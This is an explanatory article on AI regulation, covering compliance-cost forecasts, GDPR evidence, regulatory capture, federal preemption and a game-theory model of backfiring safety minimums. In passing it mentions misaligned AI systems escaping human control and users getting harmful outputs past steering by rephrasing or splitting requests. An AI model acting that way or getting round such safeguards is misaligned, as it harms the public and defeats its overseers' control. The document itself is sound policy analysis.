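# The costs and unintended effects of AI regulation, and whether safety rules can avoid becoming rules on political content

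## What do AI rules require, and what are the two worries about them?

AI regulation consists of the statutes, executive orders and agency rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is only a few years old. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and places heavier obligations on the riskier ones. In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI bills on safety, discrimination, national security and jobs (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026).

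Two objections recur in arguments about these laws. One is that a safety rule may cost more than it saves, or even increase the danger it targets. The other is that officials may use a power granted for safety to decide how AI systems answer questions about politics, race or disputed facts. Judging either objection requires knowing something about what the rules order companies to do and how companies control a model's answers.

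### How developers steer a model's answers

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text and generate new text in reply to requests. Developers shape these replies indirectly rather than writing them in advance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several stages at which they do this.

Developers first remove duplicates and harmful material from the training data, and sometimes texts that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is a further round of training that needs less computing power and a good deal of human labour. People often rate the model's outputs, and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer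 and penalises the kind they reject. The finished product usually also has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of whatever the user types, and a filter, which is software that blocks certain requests or answers.

Any deliberate shaping of answers by these means is output steering, and every legal rule about a model's output has to act through it. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The same methods work on any subject. Fine-tuning that leads a model to refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe could also lead it to refuse a request for a joke about a president. Steering is not fully reliable, because users can still obtain some harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A law can therefore make a developer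 try to steer its model, document its efforts, or pay when they fail, but it cannot guarantee a particular answer every time.

### Four things called "AI safety"

People use the phrase "AI safety" for at least four different aims, and a good deal of confusion about regulation starts there.

The most serious aim of AI rules is to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable damage. Someone could misuse the system, or it could escape human control. This category includes misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

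A second aim is to protect the people who use a product. California's law on companion chatbots, systems that can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

A separate concern is that automated systems will disadvantage job or loan applicants because of race, sex or another protected trait. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 targeted this kind of algorithmic discrimination.

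Lastly, "safety" can mean guarding against false or politically slanted answers. A July 2025 federal order, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

People disagree about whether all four belong together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that they do, because any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research, including work on bias and misinformation. They observe that people in the field often talk as though only catastrophes from future systems qualify. They consider that limit arbitrary and think each effort to prevent harm should be judged on its merits. They also want researchers who study social harms to have a voice in political discussions of safety.

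Their case is about a field of research, where a wide boundary mostly affects who reads and funds whom. It is harder to apply to an agency with legal powers, because a mandate to prevent "harm" in all four senses gives the same officials a say over both pathogens and how AI systems answer political questions.

Two governments moved the other way in 2025. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said its remit ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee chair that the body would become the AI Security Institute and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other programmes in his department would continue to work on bias. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the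 Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### From disclosure to duties on output

Laws with the same aim can require very different things of companies, and some of these requirements come much closer than others to regulating the content of a model's answers.

A disclosure duty is the most distant kind of rule, since the company must publish or report something but need not change its product. SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure duties. An analysis of an earlier draft for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and simply required developers to explain what they do about catastrophic risk. The enacted text goes slightly further by also requiring the largest developers to follow the plans they publish.

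Testing requires a judgement that disclosure can leave out, since somebody has to decide what to examine the model for and what result is good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would set national standards for independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An audit for help with biological weapons and an audit for political slant would have much the same legal form, but the auditors would ask different questions about the model.

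Under liability rules, a person who has been harmed can sue, and a court may order the company to pay. California's companion-chatbot law lets an injured person claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a broader draft bill discussed by Senate negotiators. It would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Liability can indirectly affect a wide range of content, because a developer that cannot predict which outputs will make it liable has a reason to steer its model away from more subjects than the law names.

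Licensing requires a company to get official permission before it trains or releases a model. The Senate draft comes close to this, since it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan noted that, as of mid-September 2026, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have. Such a power need not concern opinions, but an official who can delay a company's main product is in a strong position to ask for things the statute never mentions. Informal pressure of this kind is called jawboning when its purpose is to suppress or change speech.

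Duties on decisions about people, such as those in Colorado's law, apply when a company uses AI to help choose whom to hire, insure or lend to. These duties concern the outcome for the applicant, and people outside the company may never read anything the model writes. But a developer may have to change how its model scores or describes people of different groups to comply, and the rule then affects the model's output.

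Duties on output prescribe the answers themselves, and they can be modest. A companion chatbot must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, the chatbot must also display a notice at least every three hours reminding the user to take a break and stating that the chatbot is not human. The federal "woke AI" order is far looser and bars models from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". The chatbot rules and the order are both content mandates, meaning legal rules or official pressure about what a model must or must not say. Only the order invites an official to sort answers by the opinion they express, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination.

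How directly a rule governs what an AI says is thus only a rough guide to its political risk. A precise duty to display a crisis line gives officials little room for abuse, while a broad power to block releases gives them a great deal, even though it regulates answers less directly. Many statutes also combine several duties. The companion-chatbot law prescribes some output, makes operators publish their self-harm protocol, requires annual reports from July 2027 and lets injured users sue.

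### Cost, backfire and control of content

The first worry is about a rule's consequences. The milder complaint is that a rule prevents some harm, but that this benefit is smaller than the compliance cost, which is what regulated firms spend or forgo to obey. This comparison assumes that both can be measured in the same units. A rule backfires if it increases the harm it was meant to reduce. Lawmakers can often fix a rule that is too expensive by exempting small firms or cutting paperwork, but a rule that backfires would be bad even if compliance were free.

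Carvão and colleagues describe how each worry could come true. Poorly designed rules can impose burdens that outweigh the gains and can entrench existing firms. Heavy rules can also push companies to move work to places with lighter ones, or to design around a requirement in ways that keep the risk but make it harder to see. Designing around a requirement is the more serious problem for safety, because regulators would then know less than before. The survey also draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the regulated. A few large firms have much at stake in a rule, while each consumer has little, so the firms put more effort into shaping it. This is called regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery, since an agency may depend on the industry for its expertise.

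None of this shows that a given rule is a mistake. Carvão and colleagues give three reasons to regulate: companies do not bear the full cost of the accidents they cause, buyers cannot inspect a model for hidden dangers, and predictable rules can encourage long-term investment. The main difficulty is estimating *B*, because nobody has good data on how much a rule lowers the odds of a catastrophe that has not happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

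The second worry is about power, and it would remain even if every rule were cheap to follow. A legislature might grant an agency power in the name of safety, using a word such as "harm", "bias" or "truth" that is broad enough to cover political answers. Officials could then apply the law to those answers, or developers could retrain their models in advance to avoid trouble. The agency would spend its staff time and attention on disputes about opinion, leaving the catastrophic risk that justified the power unaddressed.

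People on opposite sides of American politics voice this fear. In a U.S. Department of Commerce statement announcing the change at the AI Safety Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Weeks later, the Brookings commentary *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) made a similar charge against his own administration. It objected that "ideological bias" has no clear legal meaning, so developers must guess what will satisfy the government, and it described the "woke AI" order as "coerced ideological compliance". Neither accusation establishes that officials had changed a model's answers.

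A rule can raise one of these worries without raising the other. The "woke AI" order applies only to companies that sell to the federal government, and they can meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a system prompt or similar documents. This costs little, though Brookings expects the order's vagueness to burden small firms. But the order is entirely about the content of a model's answers. Requiring a year of laboratory tests to check whether a model helps with biological weapons would ruin some developers, but would be no use to anyone who wanted to change what the model says about an election.

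### State and federal law

American states may pass their own AI laws unless federal law preempts (displaces) them, and Congress has not yet enacted a comprehensive AI statute. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) disputed that a president can block state laws by executive order, and ABC News's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were passing more of them six months after the order. The Senate draft would override state AI laws by statute, which Congress has the power to do. Developers would then face one set of obligations instead of many, and the federal government alone would hold any leverage the law gave over content.

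## What do AI rules cost, and who pays?

Most published figures for the cost of AI rules are forecasts, and most of the forecasters had a stake in the result. Agencies have to justify their proposals, trade associations want lighter rules, and think tanks often start with a settled view of regulation. The forecasts are still useful because readers can check why they disagree.

### Forecasts for the EU AI Act

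The European Commission, which drafted the AI Act, expected modest compliance costs for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the one-off cost of meeting the main requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, and recurring costs would be €5,000 to €8,000. In a summary, the Commission estimated the total for these systems at between €100 million and €500 million. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, gave a negative opinion on a draft of this one.

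The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, produced the supporting study with two consultancies. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reported the study's estimate of compliance costs as 17% of AI investment. In the study's example, compliance work for a system worth €170,000 would cost roughly €29,000.

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller estimated a total about sixty times the top of the Commission's range. Differences in the period covered can't explain a gap that wide. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that technology companies help to fund.

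The gap comes partly from the share of AI that the law treats as high-risk. A 17% overhead would apply to all AI spending if every product counted as high-risk, but the average would fall to 1.7% if only one in ten did. Mueller accepted that "the debate rests on" this fraction, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the documented procedures by which a company controls design, testing and record-keeping. Mueller warned that a small firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. In a published reply, CEPS (2021) estimated that such a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance is almost exactly Mueller's figure. But CEPS objected that only high-risk providers need a quality system, that only those without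 one pay the full price, and that later products cost less. According to the same ITIF article, Commission staff had left this cost out because most companies making AI, they reasoned, already had such systems. That is a poor reason to leave it out for a start-up with its first product, though a fair one for an established maker of medical devices.

Industry's cost estimates have since risen. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, claimed that a 50-person company making AI tools for manufacturers could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

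### Europe's delay

Nobody can yet check these forecasts against company accounts, because the EU has postponed the relevant obligations. Most obligations for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, that many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities, and that Europe had to reduce paperwork to stay competitive.

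Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026. It postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit to December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws to August 2028. On that timetable, the most expensive duties are at least a year away as of December 2026. The separate duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2025 and remain in place.

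A delay lowers costs for companies that have not prepared and wastes some of the money spent by those that prepared early. It also leaves job applicants and borrowers without the act's protections for longer. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) argues for clarifying rules, closing loopholes and untangling overlapping laws while keeping the act's protection of fundamental rights. Companies reported trouble finding compliance information, particularly when they built on open-source models. Clearer rules would save them that expense without weakening anyone's protection.

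### California's estimate for automated decisions

California's official cost calculation is the most transparent. Its privacy agency wrote rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about people. The California Department of Finance (2024) recorded an initial estimate for all the rules together of $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million of the first-year cost.

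Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains how the state's economists calculated that figure. They assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours per company, at $91.14 an hour. They did not know how many of the 52,326 companies under the privacy law used automated decisions, so they averaged a quarter, a half and all of them, which gave about 30,500. At the midpoint of 300 hours per company, the total is the published $835 million.

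The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the rule to cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about people. In its final statement, it estimated that 5,233 companies would have to comply, a tenth of those covered, and based that fraction on its own "knowledge and expertise". It put the total cost to them at $448 million over ten years, or about $86,000 per company. The estimate for the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the new total, so most of the cost that critics quote as the "California AI bill" has little to do with AI.

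Critics think the state's numbers are too low. A consultancy commissioned by CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, concluded that the state's first estimate understated costs and overstated savings (CalChamber 2025). Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the ten-year cost of the original automated-decision rule at $18 billion to $28 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the inputs he quotes. The official first-year cost plus nine later years at $125 million to $250 million a year comes to between $2 billion and $3.1 billion, and discounting would reduce that total.

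Rinehart's doubts about the hours assumed are more persuasive. Federal auditors who reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018 found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart also had three chatbots estimate the hours in the role of compliance officers. Two gave higher figures than the state's, while ChatGPT's range for the first year was 80 to 300 hours. This test mainly shows how much the estimate depends on its source.

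The state's estimate of the benefits deserves equal suspicion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* claims $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from cybercrime that the agency expects the audits and risk assessments to prevent. The agency's earlier estimate was $186 billion, so the projected benefit rose by half while the requirements became lighter. The state estimated the cost of the automated-decision rule but put no dollar value on its benefit.

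### Costs for the largest developers

Neither California nor New York appears to have published an estimate of what developers will spend to comply with SB 53 or the RAISE Act, New York's law on the same class of models. The closest official figure is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade associations called this far too low, and Rinehart cites one executive's guess of $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. Even the upper figure is less than 0.3% of a $300 million training budget.

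The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose models under the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance, so its sympathies are opposite to industry's. The analysis assumed San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff for three months, and a model that fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second. It still estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build the model.

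These calculations leave out the cost of delay. If an evaluation holds back a leading model for a month, the lost sales could be many times the evaluator's fee. A rule that requires only a published plan avoids most of that cost, but a licence required before release does not.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Measured effects are more informative than forecasts, and the best measurements come from the related field of data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations in the EU collect and use personal data. Like the AI Act, it covers many industries, requires documentation and allows large fines.

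Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied the GDPR's effect on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of which apps people choose and which ones developers find worth launching, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumers' gains from apps by about a third, mostly because of apps that were never launched. Developers rarely know in advance which apps will succeed, so when fewer are launched, some of the missing ones would have been hits.

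*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares the change in funding for young EU technology companies with the change for American ones over the same months, a method known as difference-in-differences. EU companies had 17.6% fewer weekly deals than the comparison predicted, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. With this method, anything else that affected the two markets differently in 2018 would also appear as an effect of the law. The study covers only the law's first months, when uncertainty about enforcement was greatest.

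In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to study the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Relative to similar American firms, European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%. They estimated that the law had the same effect on firms as a 20% rise in the price of data.

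None of the three studies puts a value on privacy. Storing less personal data was one of the law's purposes, so part of what Demirer and his colleagues measured was an intended effect. Some of the apps that disappeared may have mistreated their users' data, although the halving in the number of new apps is harder to justify that way. The studies show that a broad rule can cause large losses of products and investment, but they cannot show that those losses outweighed the gain in privacy.

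The results apply to some AI laws more than others. The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, including a two-person app studio. The AI Act's high-risk duties and California's automated-decision rules also cover ordinary businesses. SB 53 and RAISE apply to a handful of developers, and an app studio that uses one of those developers' models has no duties under either law.

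A more optimistic view is that rules can pay for themselves. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental regulation pushes companies to find improvements they had overlooked. Later research on this "Porter hypothesis" gives fair support to the claim that regulated firms invent more ways to meet a rule's goal, but much less to the claim that they become more profitable. Carvão and colleagues note that technical standards and public procurement have also helped to create markets. California's agency relies on the same idea when it predicts that its rules will "induce innovation by covered businesses", but it offers no measurement. It also counts the growth of firms that sell compliance expertise as an advantage, although the companies that hire them bear that expense as a compliance cost.

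### Why a fixed bill favours large firms

Much compliance work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. A lawyer needs as long to read a statute for a start-up as for a large company. The example below uses invented companies and a bill of €400,000, the disputed upper figure for a small firm's costs under the AI Act.

| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance bill | Share of revenue |
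|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start-up | €2 million | €400,000 | 20% |
| Frontier developer, same bill | €10 billion | €400,000 | 0.004% |
| Frontier developer, bill 50 times larger | €10 billion | €20 million | 0.2% |

Even when the large company pays fifty times as much, the start-up spends a hundred times as large a share of its revenue. The start-up may have to raise more money before it can sell anything, and some founders will decide not to try. The large company then faces fewer rivals, so it can benefit even from a rule it dislikes. Business customers may add to this advantage by choosing the supplier their lawyers consider safest.

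Something like this happened in online advertising and web analytics after the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the law took effect. The vendor market became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its competitors.

Legislators usually shield small companies with a size threshold. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the start-up in the table would pay nothing. This largely refutes the claim that such a law directly crushes small AI companies. But a threshold can still discourage companies from growing past it, an effect France has tested on a large scale.

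French firms take on extra obligations under labour law when they reach 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen matched French firms' administrative records with their patents. The share of firms that innovate dropped sharply just below the threshold. When demand for their products rose, firms just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than others did, presumably because growth would have brought the new obligations. They estimated that the rules lowered total innovation in France by between 5% and 6%. The loss was in incremental improvements, and they found little effect on radical inventions.

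In AI rules, too, a threshold's effect on growth depends on where it is set and how much costs rise when a firm crosses it. A firm with 49 employees may find one more hire very expensive. A developer approaching $500 million in revenue could spend $5 million on compliance, or 1% of its revenue, which is unlikely to stop it from growing. European law often bases concessions on a modest number of employees, which is closer to the French case.

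### Regulatory capture and the AI lobby

A large company has a reason to ask for rules that hurt its rivals more than they hurt it. This incentive is central to George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. Stigler observed that the state can give an industry things it cannot obtain alone, above all control over who may enter the market. He tested the theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries, and tighter where the railways had more short-haul freight to lose.

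In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the theory to technology and expects the largest firms to shape any statute written for AI. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud, which no industry wrote for itself. But lawsuits are expensive and unpredictable too, and they can favour large companies with lawyers on staff. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) argues that a developer who is held responsible for everything later users do with a model cannot safely release it as open source, so only closed products under tight contractual control would remain. She suggests that this might be why some AI companies did not mind regulation, though she offers no evidence about their motives.

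AI companies have supported some regulations and opposed others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. The following month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials against treating general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A year later, its competitor Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a less strict Californian bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a campaign group with more than $100 million that favours light regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules.

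Companies that fight most binding duties do not appear to be trying to regulate their rivals out of business. They may still capture a law by weakening it, which Stigler's theory also allows. An endorsement could reflect conviction, commercial advantage or both, and outsiders can seldom tell which. It is easier to judge whether the rule itself keeps competitors out. A licence does so by design, while a reporting duty that begins at $500 million in revenue gives a large company little protection from a small one.

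The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* criticised an earlier version of RAISE for requiring outside auditors. It warned that a shortage of auditors could delay even rich developers and let the few qualified firms charge high fees. Illinois now requires independent audits under its frontier AI law, signed in July 2026, which should soon show whether these problems occur in practice.

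### State laws and federal preemption

A company that releases one model across the United States may have to comply with the laws of every state that regulates it. Strict laws add costs, but so do differences between mild ones, because lawyers must compare their definitions, deadlines and reporting forms. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026).

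Supporters of preemption say that a single federal law would remove this duplication. They also argue that if a developer follows the strictest large state's rules everywhere, California's legislators in effect make policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out. Complying with fifty sets of rules is also hardest for companies too small to employ a specialist for each.

However, the number of bills overstates the problem for frontier developers. Many of the bills cover narrower matters, and the three state laws on the most capable models are deliberately similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template in California, New York and Illinois that has "effectively become a national standard". Illinois and California also bar their own cities from adding rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI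 Laws* notes that all three laws let a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. Congress could therefore reduce the duplication by writing such a standard, without first overriding the state laws.

Support for the template also crosses the usual political lines. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's cost estimates, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for laws on hiring, lending and chatbots, where states have adopted different definitions and the regulated businesses are often small.

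The effect of preempting state AI laws depends largely on what would replace them. A moratorium in a 2025 budget bill would have displaced state rules without a comparable federal law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. President Trump then tried to deter state legislation by executive order. Later proposals have combined preemption with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Dunne notes that the draft's compulsory outside assessments would be more demanding than the AI Act's procedure, which lets manufacturers certify their own products.

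Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, and the Senate draft that would pair preemption with a duty of care came in September. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Any that haven't passed when the session ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork to survive the change of control but think the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

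## Can a safety rule make AI less safe?

A safety rule makes AI less safe when people respond to it in ways that add more risk than the rule removes. One argument that AI companies would respond this way comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Several more come from people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity but doubt that regulation will help.

### Two companies and two minimums

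*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a product that two companies build in turn. The maker trains a general-purpose model, and the adapter turns it into a product for a particular field, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. Each company chooses how much to invest in performance and how much in safety, and the adapter builds on the levels of both that the maker has reached.

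Customers pay more for better performance and for greater safety. The companies split this revenue in a fixed proportion, and each company's payoff is its share minus the cost of its own work. That cost grows with the square of the improvement, so twice the improvement costs four times as much. If either company withdraws, both receive nothing.

Before anyone invests, a regulator announces two safety minimums, one for the maker's model and one for the adapter's finished product. Either can be zero. A minimum is weak if it is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached without a rule. A weak minimum may seem harmless, since the product they would have built anyway meets it.

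The paper's main example shows how a safety rule can do damage. Revenue is the sum of performance and safety, the companies split it equally, and each improvement costs the square of its size. Performance and safety do not affect each other's costs, so one can work out safety separately.

Without a rule, an extra unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and the company that supplied it keeps half. Each company therefore invests up to 0.25, where a little more safety would cost as much as the company would earn from it. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 from this safety and spends 0.0625 on it, a net gain of 0.1875. Performance adds the same net gain, so each company's total payoff is 0.375.

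Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 in the finished product and nothing from the maker. Before the rule, if the maker had done no safety work, the adapter would still have added only 0.25 and revenue would have fallen. Under the rule, the adapter must then reach 0.4 alone or leave the market. The maker collects half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety. The adapter obeys the law by raising its contribution from 0.25 to 0.4, but customers get a less safe product than before.

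The maker switches once half the minimum exceeds 0.1875, so any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this example. The table applies the paper's formulas to several combinations.

| Minimum for the maker | Minimum for the finished product | Maker adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Maker's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
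| none | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| none | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A stricter minimum of 0.6 on the finished product improves safety, but the adapter does all the safety work and loses most of its profit. A minimum that applies only to the maker also improves safety, because the adapter still adds its usual 0.25.

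With well-chosen minimums on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. This is possible because each company keeps only half the revenue from its own safety work, so without a rule both do less than would be best for the pair. Promising each other to do more would not fix this, because the maker knows that the adapter, which moves last, would gain by going back to 0.25. A legal minimum prevents the adapter from doing that.

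The problem extends beyond this example. Laufer and his colleagues prove that every game with this kind of cost has some weak minimum that backfires, provided both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a minimum. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies could bargain over how to split the revenue, and found that a minimum could still backfire.

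The table also shows that the maker gains whenever the regulator constrains only the adapter. Large developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer rules on the uses of AI, though many people prefer such rules for other reasons. *Innovation Can't Win*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that good regulation restricts applications and leaves the underlying technology alone. City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) similarly faulted New York's RAISE bill for treating models as the key point of control. The game suggests that a lax rule on applications alone is the most dangerous way to carry out this position, though it does not refute the position itself.

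### Would real companies behave this way?

Nobody has tested the model on real companies. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compared the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. But he wrote that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". The model treats safety as a single number and assumes that companies always obey or withdraw. Most of the results concern one maker and one adapter.

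The assumption that customers pay for safety matters most. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from them (Arbel 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company in the game would invest in it, so a rule could not reduce their investment. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought the product, so the mechanism is more plausible for everyday errors, such as a wrong summary of a patient's notes, than for the catastrophes that frontier laws address.

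*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. It models one maker supplying several competing adapters, and finds that a minimum safety standard for either the maker or the adapters never lowers safety. The results differ because the adapters respond differently when the maker does less safety work. In the first game, the adapter adds the same 0.25 however safe the AI model already is, so it doesn't make up the shortfall until a rule forces it to. Tsoy's adapters bear the cost of accidents and raise safety to a target of their own, so they would make up the shortfall anyway, and a weak minimum changes nothing. A survey of how companies that build on general AI models respond when those models get worse would help show which assumption is more realistic. Tsoy does find that very strict rules can drive adapters away from AI or push the maker out of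 the market, and the analysis leaves out catastrophic risk.

Existing frontier laws mostly avoid this problem. SB 53 and RAISE place their duties on AI developers, an approach that cannot backfire in either theoretical model. The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and downstream companies, though those for high-risk uses have not yet taken effect. The warning applies better to a state law that sets a weak standard for employers who use hiring software and places no duties on the company that built it.

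### Safety staff on the wrong problem

The arguments from people who worry about extinction do not depend on free-riding. The best-known collection is *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. It presents the arguments as short stories, which 1a3orn says illustrate patterns more than they predict events.

In one story, an engineer called Alice is the best safety researcher at her company. The regulator will not approve the company's new model because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, which breaches an equity clause. Alice thinks this flaw is minor and wants to investigate capabilities that nobody has fully explored. Her manager tells her to work only on the approval, so the company complies fully with the law, but she stops looking for the danger that worries her.

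Compliance work could raise catastrophic risk in this way only if it fell to the same people who would have found the danger, and the company could not or would not hire more. That is plausible at a small developer with a few specialists. It is less plausible at a company that can assign the paperwork to lawyers and testers, though a safety team may still have to answer their questions. The law would also have to mix several meanings of "safety", so that a minor fault of one kind could block work on a serious fault of another.

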